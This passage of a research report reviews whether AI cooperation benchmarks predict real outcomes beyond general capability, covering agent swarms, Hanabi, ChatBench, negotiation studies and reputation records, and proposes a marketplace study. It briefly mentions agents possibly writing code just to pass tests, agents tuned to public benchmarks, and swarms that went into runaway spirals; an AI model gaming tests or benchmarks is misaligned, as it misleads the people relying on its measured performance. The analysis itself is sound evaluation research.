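In another of Anthropic's experiments from August 2026, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent held private facts that, when combined, favoured the right one. The researchers ran 400 episodes for each model. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

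Here the solo results are too uniformly high to explain why one group did better than another. The differences must come from whether agents shared what they knew and persuaded the others. But Anthropic found that group performance rose with the models' intelligence, so a general capability index might predict group performance even though solo performance on the same task doesn't. A study of incremental validity should therefore control for both general capability and solo performance.

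On longer projects, researchers have to decide which output to count. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents work for 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game. It tracked the share of proposed code changes that ended up in the finished program and how much the agents worked on one another's files.

With 80 agents, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, but mainly because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a lot of shared work. A manager couldn't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether agents had worked together or avoided one another.

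The games were all bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people and were very hard to learn. Players' judgments would be the most meaningful criterion, but they could not distinguish models that coordinated well from those that coordinated badly, because every swarm failed.

A large output can also come from work that needs little cooperation. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. The agents with the forum appear to have found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of their discoveries were in parts of the code where the independent agents had not been told to look. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable within the same parts of the code. The number of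 flaws found would therefore be a poor criterion unless both methods had the same freedom to search.

### Cursor's old and new swarms

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, compared two versions of its own agent-team software on a much larger job. Each swarm had to rebuild the database program SQLite from 835 pages of documentation, with planner agents dividing up the work and worker agents carrying it out. Cursor then measured how many of a hidden set of database tests the result passed. The agents did not know the tests existed, which reduces the risk that they wrote code just to pass them.

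Both versions used the same four combinations of models and the same time budget. After four hours, the new swarms passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and the old ones between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5 in both roles, the old swarm had more than 70,000 conflicts between its agents' changes by the time Cursor paused it, within two hours. The new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

The models stayed the same, so the improvement came from the software. The new software also reduced the spread between model combinations from 66 percentage points to 12, and every combination later passed all the tests. PieArena's planning software also narrowed the differences between negotiators.

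Cost still varied a great deal. The Decoder lists $1,339 for a swarm in which Opus 4.8 planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 carried out the work, and $10,565 for one that used GPT-5.5 in both roles. A company choosing between swarms that all finish the job would care about that difference, so cost per finished project could be a better criterion than the test results. However, much of the difference reflects the models' prices rather than how well the agents cooperated.

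The comparison has no usable solo baseline. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", for $5,153 and $20,057, but graded the results only informally. Lin's description suggests that each run was a swarm with one model in every role, so these runs would not show what a single agent could have built.

Cursor also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model's swarms went into runaway spirals. The company had no time to fix them by adjusting the instructions, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. That was reasonable for a comparison of software, but the published results leave out the system that would have best tested a cooperation benchmark, because a good one should have predicted the spirals.

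## Ratings by human partners: Hanabi, ChatBench and later studies

Cursor could grade its swarms by running database tests. When a system works with a person, researchers can also ask that person to rate it as a partner. But a 2021 experiment with the card game Hanabi found that a partnership can produce good results even when people rate it badly.

### Two Hanabi partners with similar scores

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, two players try to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in ascending order. Each player sees the other's hand but not their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives one of a limited number of hints, such as pointing out every red card in the partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game, and a perfect game scores 25. Because players can say so little, each has to work out why the other gave a particular hint.

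In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows hand-written rules. Other-Play learned the game by reinforcement learning, practising and adjusting to what scored well, and was trained to play well with partners it had never met.

Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people favoured SmartBot on seven of eight comparison questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood. The exception was mental effort. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, even though one of them had totalled 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

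Other-Play's behaviour was hard to interpret. One participant gave it several hints that it did not act on, and said there no longer seemed any point in working with it. Its training assumes that its partners were trained the same way, which human players were not. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Ratings therefore depended partly on who gave them. Across all the games, participants' agreement that the team was playing well correlated with the score at only about 0.28, and their ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with it.

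Self-play scores would not have shown which agent played best with people either. Siu and colleagues collected published scores for Hanabi agents, although the earlier studies had tested them under different conditions. Other-Play averaged 24.1 in self-play and 15.8 with people. SAD+AUX averaged 24.0 in self-play but 9.2 with people, and a rule-based agent averaged 12.6 in self-play but 15.0 with people.

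### Predicting the ratings of eight agents

Two agents are too few to show what predicts a rating. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to a validity study. The researchers first measured how each agent played in games with other AI agents. Then 241 people played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight, and rated each one on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities. The researchers summed six of these ratings and correlated the total with the earlier measurements. They also repeated the analysis without one of the eight agents because it moved at random.

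| Measure of the agent | Correlation with ratings, all eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score in self-play | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Score in cross-play with unrelated agents | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Score with human partners | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| How often it discarded a card it knew was playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| How closely its moves were linked to its partner's next move | 0.517 | 0.332 |

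The correlations in the first column mostly reflect people's dislike of a partner that plays at random, and they shrink when that agent is excluded. Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's scores with other AI agents predict its ratings better than its scores with people do. Self-play scores are the better predictor only when the random agent is included. The last row has the strongest correlation in both columns, but it comes from a curved fit, which can follow the data more closely than the straight lines used for the other rows.

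These figures allow a rough calculation of incremental validity against human ratings. Hanabi agents have no general capability score, so let self-play stand in for skill and cross-play for cooperation with strangers. Across the seven agents that could play, the two scores correlate at about 0.71. If each agent received a similar number of ratings, the earlier formula gives

ΔR² = (0.047 − 0.168 × 0.71)² / (1 − 0.71²) ≈ 0.011

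Cross-play therefore explains about 1% of the variation in ratings beyond what self-play explains. The term in brackets is negative, so among agents with equal self-play scores, the ones that did better with unfamiliar AI partners got slightly worse ratings from people. The semipartial correlation is about 0.10 in absolute value, below the 0.15 that Hunsley and Meyer suggest even for a third predictor.

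This estimate is not firm, because the hundreds of ratings cover only seven agents and one unusual agent could change the result. Differences between raters also add noise, and averaging each agent's ratings might reveal stronger correlations. Other-Play and SmartBot received comparable ratings this time, which may reflect the large share of experienced players in the 2021 experiment.

Better questionnaires would remove some of the noise in these ratings. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed scales for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. It used data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person and with two kinds of agent. Even with a more reliable scale, researchers would still need ratings of many more agents.

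### ChatBench and the same questions with a person added

Researchers can also measure what people achieve with a system rather than what they think of it. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They put each question 50 times to GPT-4o and 50 times to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model. People recruited online then answered some of the same questions alone, followed by others with one of the two models as a chatbot. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer. The published data, including pilot studies, contain 7,336 conversations.

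Researchers usually run such a benchmark by pasting in the whole question and requiring a single letter in reply. The resulting accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from what people achieved with the same model. Letting the model answer freely cut the difference to 10 points. Across questions, a model's accuracy alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. If working with a person had made no difference, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding people's unaided accuracy as a second predictor raised it only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

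Much of the gap came from how people phrased their questions. In one item, a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and the person must pick which of four numbers it could not have been. Someone who asks the chatbot only how rounding works may get a correct explanation and still choose wrongly. Only 34% of conversations matched the benchmark's assumed pattern, in which the person repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. Chang and colleagues also examined cases where GPT-4o always answered correctly alone but the person working with it submitted a wrong answer. The model had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these cases.

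People also corrected mistakes, more often with the weaker model. The two models were 25 points apart on their own, but only 9 points apart when people used them from the start and 5 points apart when people attempted each question first. GPT-4o still came out ahead, so the standard benchmark ranked the two models correctly, though it predicted results on individual questions and the size of the gap poorly. A comparison of two models cannot show how often a benchmark would get the order right. Because the gap narrowed, any benchmark, of cooperation or of capability, would have smaller differences to predict.

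Because human participants are expensive, Chang and colleagues trained a language model to imitate their users. On new questions, accuracy with the imitation users correlated with accuracy with real users at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. The models' accuracy when answering alone correlated with accuracy with real users at 0.49 and 0.61, so the improvement for Llama was small.

Imitating users may be harder in open-ended work. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) compared pairs that had to reproduce a visual layout from instructions. People described the layout bit by bit, while most of the language models described all of it in their first message, and the researchers had difficulty getting the models to write instructions as people do. The pairs with a person finished further from the target than the AI pairs, so a score earned with an AI partner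 would have overstated the result with a person.

### Separating solo ability from ability with a partner

The accuracy of a pair depends on the person as well as the system. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separated the two using item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

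Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. For example, a person with a θ of 0 who works alone has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1. If their κ is 1.5, their chance with an AI partner is 62%.

Their data covered 667 people, who again worked with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. People with high solo ability did best overall, but those with low solo ability gained the most.

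*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reanalyses the argument, suggests that κ is not just θ plus a fixed bonus. If it were, one ability per person would be enough, but a model with separate abilities predicted the data better by 50.9 units of log-predictive density (standard error 10.2). κ also appears to measure more than a readiness to copy the AI's answer. Copying should help only on questions that the AI can solve, but the people who gained most on those questions also tended to gain most on the ones it can't (a correlation of 0.80).

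Perspective-taking, which psychologists call theory of mind, helps explain the difference. Here it means working out what the AI does and doesn't know and adjusting one's messages accordingly. Riedl and Weidmann report that people who were better at it performed better with AI but not when working alone. *Claims of emergence* adds that people with a score of zero got no benefit from AI, but the estimate behind that claim is −0.07 with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, too wide to rule out a substantial benefit.

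These findings describe human users. The study included only two AI systems, so it could not estimate a comparable pair of abilities for them. The findings still suggest a risk in using human partners' results as a criterion. If a firm gives one system to its most skilful communicators and another to everyone else, the first system will look better at cooperating.

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether better perspective-taking makes an AI system a better partner. They took four techniques that raise scores on theory-of-mind tests, two using instructions and two using extra training, and applied them to versions of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which then conversed with simulated users. None of the techniques gave a statistically significant improvement on ChatBench questions, programming or document editing.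 Overall accuracy on the ChatBench questions changed by between −1.76 and +0.25 points.

The GPT-4o versions improved significantly in emotional-support conversations. But when 100 people talked to the different versions and ranked their replies, the gains were often too small for them to notice. All the versions started from the same base model, so general capability stayed nearly constant, and a higher social score brought little that a partner could use or see. A test with larger improvements might produce a different result.

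### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Gong and colleagues' participants may have missed small improvements. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, found that people may also prefer the arrangement that helps their group less. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a good trade could make two players better off. Every group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model, Gemini-2.5-Flash:

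- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players decided on each turn whether to use the help. Afterwards they said which kind they would want if they played again. The researchers measured surplus as a share of the most a group could have gained, and compared it with an average of 0.537 for groups without AI.

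| Form of help | People who would choose it again | Change in group surplus | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | +0.006 | 1.00 |
| Coach | 15.2% | +0.026 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +0.084 | 0.10 |
| None of them | 21.4% | n/a | n/a |

People preferred the adviser by a wide margin, and several said they liked keeping control. The evidence that the delegate helped more is weaker. Its gain was significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI came from an earlier study, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The model also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider an adviser's or a coach's suggestions.

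A plausible reason for the difference is that players in the adviser games did not know each other's valuations, so they could not easily tell how much the group lost when they ignored the adviser or made its offers smaller, as they often did. Accepted trades that began with the AI created an average joint surplus of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players devised themselves. Project Deal's participants, who were about as satisfied with the weaker model's deals as with the stronger model's, may have missed some of their losses for a similar reason.

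Zhu and colleagues warn that designers who rely on preferences alone can be misled. They also point out that the cautious, even swaps people favour may build trust, which brings no reward in a single game. A bigger problem for cooperation benchmarks is that all three forms of help used the same model. The difference between 44% and 19% comes entirely from how the software shared out control, so no test of the model alone could have predicted it.

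### Many systems, but scripted partners

The studies with human partners cover between two and eight AI systems. The newest large test, reported in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 models but has no human participants. Its 240 tasks are drawn from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and recorded negotiations. Each model did each task alone with all the facts, then with a helpful teammate, and then with a teammate who caused a problem, for example by hiding a mistake or going quiet. The difficult teammate followed a script, and language models played the other teammates. Only tasks that a model had solved alone counted towards its score.

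At their ordinary settings, the models scored between 19.1 and 76.6 out of 100. Wu and colleagues found that models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points, and concluded that being a good teammate is a distinct ability. However, across the 18 models, the number of tasks a model solved alone correlates with its teammate score at about 0.83, so solo performance accounts for about 69% of the variation in teammate scores. The rest could reflect a distinct cooperative ability, or noise and narrower skills. Telling these apart would require an outcome measured outside the test.

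One result also shows how a partner's rating could reward the wrong behaviour. In some tasks, the model had to agree on a split of resources with a teammate who pressed for a worse one and threatened to leave. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic asked what the teammate needed in 99% of runs, then accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81%. They reached the best deal for both sides in 14%. A human teammate who got their way after considerate questions might give the model a top rating. These deals still reached 95% of the best total on average, so the pair would lose little and the loss would be especially easy to overlook.

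Some researchers want evaluation to include people routinely. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that benchmarks still rank agents in isolation and that developers rarely optimise for users' learning, well-judged trust or control. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) examines how model capability and task conditions influence collaboration with people. A validity study would need to control for capability and have a cooperation score for each model. Nobody appears to have published capability measures, cooperation scores and human partners' results together for a large set of current systems.

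### Ratings, results and the choice to return

In these studies, how people rated a partner, how well they did with it and whether they would work with it again did not always match. Hanabi players rated Other-Play poorly but scored as well with it as with SmartBot. Players in *Choose Your Agent* would return to the adviser, although the delegate appears to have helped their groups more.

Ratings take a minute to collect and can reveal problems before they affect the score, such as the ignored hints that made some Hanabi players give up on their partner. But they are opinions, like the supervisors' ratings in research on emotional intelligence. A system can earn a high rating by being polite or compliant, or by giving better answers. In the last case, the rating measures general capability, which leaves less for a cooperation score to explain. More successful agents can even get worse ratings.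 In PieArena, agents with better reputations had a slight tendency to take less of the surplus.

The best evidence that a system cooperates well is what people achieve with it, provided researchers also know what the people and the system can do alone. Suppose people solve half of a set of problems unaided. System A solves 90% alone and 70% with people, while system B solves 70% alone and 72% with people. An employer would see almost no difference between the two partnerships. A regression on the solo scores would predict much better results for A's partnerships, and a useful cooperation score would explain why they don't do better. Researchers also have to measure the result for the whole group rather than for one member.

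Willingness to return matters most where the relationship itself has value, as it does between a firm and its suppliers. It is weaker evidence of cooperation, because people may return to a system that flatters them or leaves them in charge. The players in *Choose Your Agent* also answered only a hypothetical question, with no money at stake. Their answers would have been stronger evidence if they had played a fourth game for money with the kind of help they chose. The researchers could then also have seen whether anyone switched to the delegate after learning what the groups had earned.

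## Why usable criteria are scarce, and what study would supply one

A single study would have to meet five requirements to settle whether a cooperation score predicts anything that general capability scores miss. Something real must depend on the outcome, and the study must compare many different systems. Each system needs a general capability score, and a cooperation score from before the outcome occurred. The outcome must be measured separately from both tests. The existing evidence falls into seven groups, and each fails to meet at least one requirement.

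| Evidence | Real stakes | Many different AI systems | Cooperation score beforehand | General capability score | Independent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams and managers | Yes | No, people | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Costless-help office | No | No, 8 models | Yes | Yes | None recorded |
| Negotiation contests | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Simulated markets | No | No, about 10 at most | No | No | Partly |
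| Project Deal and Project Swap | Yes | No, Claude models only | No | No | Yes |
| Company deployments | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Human partners | Partly | No, 8 at most | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Research on people comes closest to supplying a usable criterion. Weidmann and colleagues had a laboratory team score, an intelligence score and a record of promotions, although some of the promotions may have come before the test. The negotiation contests used either 197 sets of instructions on one model or 13 models with no separate cooperation test. The closest they had to a cooperation score was a rating of how warm the instructions were.

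In the six rows about AI, real stakes and cooperation scores almost never occur together.

### Few models, and short lives

When Wu and colleagues tested 18 models as teammates in autumn 2026, 13 of them had come out that September or October. A researcher who followed the same models' deals for a year would probably end up with data on superseded models. Model names can also be ambiguous. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had September and October versions, and the researchers had to take care to match their results to the right one.

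Leaderboards list far more entries than distinct models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 421 configurations from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. Only 96 of the 421 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

Zhu also found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Model size played a similar role in Kearns's older sample, but developers of leading models mostly no longer publish it. If newer systems do better at everything, a cooperation score, a mathematics score and a company's profits from its agents can all rise together without one explaining another. A study therefore has to run all its systems over the same few weeks or control for release date.

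### Outcomes that belong to pairs

A cooperation score describes a single system, but the outcome of a deal depends on at least two parties, so a system's good results may be due to the counterparts it happened to meet.

Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by fixing the partner. Wu and colleagues gave every model the same scripted teammate and the same three small models in the other roles. This makes the scores comparable, but they only describe how models behave with those partners. Outside a test, a system meets whichever agents other firms have chosen, and a successful system may attract better partners.

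### Private records and measures that disagree

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, study agents that help maintain industrial equipment. They want to compare test results with how often human operators override an agent, how much incidents fall and how many false alarms occur. They have none of this data, and say getting it would take partnerships with industry. Negotiation records are likely to be even harder to obtain, because they reveal what a buyer was willing to pay.

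Even with better access, researchers would still have to choose which outcome to use. In Project Deal, the stronger model clearly got better prices, but its owners were not detectably happier. Wu and colleagues found a similar conflict between two measures of the same deals. When a teammate presses for a worse split of resources, a model scores 1 for reaching the best split, 0.5 for holding firm without reaching it, and 0 for giving in.

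Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest score of the 18 models, 53%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest, 7.5%. But Nemotron ended 17% of its negotiations without a deal, and Gemini ended none that way. If a failed negotiation counts as zero points, Nemotron's teams earned about 75% of the best possible total and Gemini's about 93%. Across all 18 models, the two measures correlate at −0.55, so a benchmark that predicted one well would tend to rank the models in the wrong order on the other.

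This disagreement affects the most promising part of the test. Wu and colleagues measure eight abilities, and seven of them correlate with general capability at 0.75 to 0.95. The eighth, handling conflict, correlates at −0.34, so it has the most room to add information. But nobody can say whether a high score on it is good without first deciding how bad a failed negotiation is.

### How many systems a study needs

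An approximate formula gives the number of systems a study needs:

N ≈ 7.85 · (1 − R²) / ΔR²

Here R² is the share of variance in the outcome that both scores explain together, and the constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which general capability correlates with the outcome at 0.60 and the cooperation score at 0.55.

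| Correlation between the two scores | Gain (ΔR²) | Systems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.212 | 16 |
| 0.40 | 0.114 | 36 |
| 0.60 | 0.056 | 81 |
| 0.80 | 0.014 | 361 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small, so the first figure should be nearer 19. The last figure is almost four times Zhu's 96 fully tested configurations.

Recent evidence places at least one cooperation score beyond the last row of the table. Wu and colleagues found that their teamwork scores for 17 models had a correlation of 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which summarises ability in coding, science, general knowledge and multi-step tasks. The index therefore accounts for 85% of the variation in the teamwork scores, even though those scores cover only tasks that each model could solve alone. The teamwork scores' correlation with ratings from Chatbot Arena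 (now called LMArena) was only 0.76, which is another reason to be wary of the costless-help experiment's figure of 0.16.

Suppose general capability again correlates with a real outcome at 0.60. For the teamwork score to add a semipartial correlation of 0.15, the bottom of Hunsley and Meyer's reasonable range, it would have to correlate with the outcome at about 0.61, slightly higher than general capability does. A study would need about 215 systems to confirm the gain. Wu and colleagues say researchers must test whether the score predicts a model's contribution to other team tasks, beyond what general capability predicts, before anyone uses it to choose models for teams.

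The same shortage limits research on other abilities. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used 23 models from six families to test whether four common-sense benchmarks predict performance on eight further tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what somebody falsely believes. No correlation remained significant once they controlled for model size, family and scores on general benchmarks. If those controls explained 36% of the variation in performance, a sample of 23 models could reliably detect a benchmark's added predictive value only if it explained about 16 percentage points more, so the study could have missed smaller gains.

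Their other analysis is a better guide for cooperation research. They fitted an equation to five of the families, used it to predict the sixth, and repeated this for each family in turn. For the false-belief task, an equation that used only size and general benchmarks did worse than guessing the average (an R² of −0.28). Adding the common-sense scores raised R² to 0.48. The gain was smaller on a task about physical plausibility, and there was none on sarcasm. Unfortunately, all eight outcomes were themselves tests.

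### What unreliable measures do

These sample sizes assume perfect measurement. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that would recur if researchers measured again, and imperfect reliability shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

With the best instruments, measurement error weakens correlations only slightly. Wu and colleagues report a split-half reliability of 0.99 for their tasks, and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* reports 0.93 for its questionnaire on how cooperative a partner seems. At these reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.50 between the two measures would appear as 0.48.

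But 0.93 is the questionnaire's internal consistency, meaning that one person answers its related questions similarly. Two people may still disagree about the same system. If a single person's rating had a reliability of 0.30, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.27, and detecting it would take about 98 systems instead of 24. Averaging ten people's ratings would raise the reliability to 0.81 and reduce the number of systems needed to about 31. Researchers can therefore partly compensate for having few systems by recruiting more raters for each one.

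Noise in the general capability score can also create a false gain, as Westfall and Yarkoni showed in simulations. Suppose that a cooperation score adds nothing: general capability truly correlates at 0.60 with the outcome and 0.80 with the cooperation score, and the cooperation score correlates with the outcome at exactly their product, 0.48. If the general capability score has a reliability of 0.80, the calculated gain is 0.019, larger than the genuine gain of 0.014 in the table. Adding more systems doesn't remove the false gain and makes it look more certain.

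A researcher can reduce the risk by controlling for several general scores instead of one. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the others. On a group of benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, using three general factors instead of one cut the squared error by about 4% of the total variation. Three factors did better with simple linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, so this is modest evidence that a single index misses something.

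### Ranking agents by how well scores carry over

Leaderboards usually rank agents by average score. Patel and colleagues propose judging a ranking by its predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between an agent's rank on the tasks in the test and its rank on tasks outside it. They cite a contest with 149 teams in which organisers compared public results with results on hidden tasks. The rank correlation was 0.69 for 20 entries in planning and −0.13 for 13 entries in carrying out the plans, though the interval for the second figure runs from about −0.64 to 0.45.

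Patel and colleagues suggest three checks. The easiest sets aside a random portion of the tasks. A harder one ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and tests them on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewrites the tasks without changing their meaning, by rephrasing a request, renaming a machine, shifting a date or adding irrelevant detail. Each agent would receive a combined score that rewards a high average and penalises unstable ranks and uneven results. They have not yet run the main study or fixed the weights in this score.

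The proposal would detect agents whose builders had tuned them to a public test, which apparently happened in the Concordia contest. But it compares one test with another, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that all three checks stay inside a single benchmark. A cooperation score could pass all three and still measure only general capability.

The public and hidden tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark put about 94% of pairs of entries in the same order. But the capability index already explains 85% of the ranking, so this stability may mostly reflect general capability. A benchmark should still be stable on hidden tasks before anyone funds a study with real outcomes, because an unstable score will not predict them.

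### Counting systems instead of models

If there are too few models, researchers could count each combination of model, instructions and software as a separate system, since performance depends on the software as well as the model, as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) also notes. Testing 20 models with five kinds of software each would give 100 systems.

Systems built on the same model will tend to succeed and fail together, so 100 systems built on 20 models, five per model, would provide less information than 100 independent ones. If the outcomes of two systems with the same model correlate at 0.80, the 100 systems provide about as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.80), or 24, independent ones. An analysis that treated all 100 as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

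Tests on new systems have a related problem. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted the results of coding agents left out of its calculations, but each agent's model and software had already appeared separately in those calculations. This is a fair test for a firm that recombines familiar parts, but a firm about to buy a newly released model needs a harder one, such as Gevers and Daelemans's prediction for an unseen model family.

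Extra software is more useful in a narrower study that keeps the model fixed, as the Concordia contest did.

### Reputation records

Public ratings of agents would supply many systems and an outcome reported by real counterparts, but almost all existing records lack proof of any payment or task. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that only 3% of the agents registered on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. On BNB Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 reviews. Of the 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures that reviewers had entered in the score field. For agents registered on more than one blockchain, ratings on one did not correlate significantly with ratings on another, and a benchmark has little chance of predicting both records of an agent if they disagree.

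Requiring proof of payment would remove many fake reviews, but an owner could still abandon a bad record and start again under a new name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice in *Tempting the Agent*. A good reputation attracts business, which gives the owner a reason to protect it, but it also increases the amount the owner could steal before starting again.

Suppose customers entrust an agent with $2,000 a week, on which it honestly earns $50, and its owner could disappear with $1,200. If a new identity needs ten weeks at half the usual earnings to recover, cheating costs the owner $250 in lost earnings and is very profitable, but if recovery takes a year without income, cheating costs $2,600 and is unprofitable. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit that owners lose if they cheat, but the deposit also makes honest business more expensive.

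When agents can easily take new identities, researchers lose track of the worst outcomes, because the bad record stays with the abandoned name and the same agent reappears as a newcomer with no history. Ratings could become a usable criterion if a marketplace verified owners, recorded each change of model and accepted reviews only from paying customers.

### A study that could settle the question

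A marketplace or a large firm that makes many similar purchases, such as freight or office supplies, would be well placed to run the study. The study would need six steps.

1. Choose about 50 systems, each with a different model and the same software, from as many developers as possible.
2. Before any trading, give every system the cooperation test, several general benchmarks and a solo version of the work. Publish the scores and the planned analysis.
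3. Assign systems to principals and counterparts at random, so that no system gets the easiest customers.
4. Have each system deal with many counterparts, and with some of them more than once.
5. Name the outcomes in advance, and say which one matters most.
6. Repeat the prediction, with the same equation, on systems that were not in the first round.

By the formula, 48 systems are enough to detect a semipartial correlation of 0.30, Hunsley and Meyer's ideal, if general capability accounts for 36% of the variation. Random assignment is harder when people trade their own belongings, because each item can change hands only once. The organisers could run several markets in parallel with the same people and goods, then choose at random which market's trades to carry out. Every market would then have real stakes while it ran. In Project Deal, by contrast, the organisers chose the real market in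 advance and gave every agent in it the same model.

The analysis has to separate what each side contributed:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + (ab)_ij + e

y_ij is the outcome when system *i* acts for the buyer and system *j* for the seller. μ is the average outcome, and a_i and b_j are how much each system usually raises or lowers it. (ab)_ij is any effect specific to that pairing, and e is the chance variation in a single deal.

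Suppose the average joint surplus is $30. System A's deals average $33 across all its counterparts, $3 above average, and System B's average $28, $2 below. Together they should produce about $31. If they average $36 over many meetings, the pairing itself adds another $5, perhaps because A asks questions that B answers readily. A single deal worth $38 would then include $2 of luck. Separating the effect of the pairing from luck requires repeated meetings between the same two systems.

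The cooperation score has to predict a_i, the part that stays with a system when its counterpart changes. Weidmann and Deming used random teams to isolate the same quantity in people.

Spreading deals across counterparts measures a_i much better than repeating them with one. Suppose the variance is 1 for lasting differences between systems, 1 for differences specific to a pairing, and 16 for luck in a single deal. Forty deals with one counterpart would measure a_i with a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1 + 16/40), or 0.42. Forty deals spread evenly over ten counterparts would give 1 / (1 + 1/10 + 16/40), or 0.67. With 50 systems, each acting for buyers in 40 deals and for sellers in 40, the study would need 2,000 deals. At Project Deal's average price of about $22, the goods would total about $44,000.

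Sensible outcomes include the joint surplus per attempted deal (counting failures as zero), the principal's own gain, whether the goods arrived as described, whether people later paid to use or deal with the same agent again, and any loss to outsiders, such as higher prices for customers. If the outcomes were independent, testing all five at the 5% level would give up to about a 23% chance of at least one false success. Testing each at 1% keeps that chance below 5% but raises the number of systems needed from 48 to about 71. Naming one main outcome and treating the others as supporting evidence avoids this increase. Joint surplus is the natural choice for a test of cooperation, because a system can increase its principal's gain just by taking more from the other side.

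Models are replaced quickly, which helps in the last step. Within months, developers will have released new systems, and the researchers can score them, predict their results and run a second, smaller round of trading. Some of the new systems should come from developers who were absent from the first round.

### What would count for and against cooperation scores

The study would support a cooperation score if, among systems of equal general capability, higher scores went with greater joint surplus by at least a preset margin, and if the score also reduced prediction error for the new systems. The gain would have to remain after controlling for several general benchmarks, release date and solo performance on the same kind of work. If it disappeared after controlling for solo performance, the cooperation test would have measured a narrower skill, such as reading contracts accurately.

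If the score improved predictions for the first 50 systems but not for the new ones, that would count against it. So would a reliable negative relationship between the score and the outcome, although a firm could still use the score as a warning. The result could also differ by outcome. A score that predicted greater joint surplus and a smaller gain for the principal would measure cooperation well but would be a poor guide for a firm that cares only about price.

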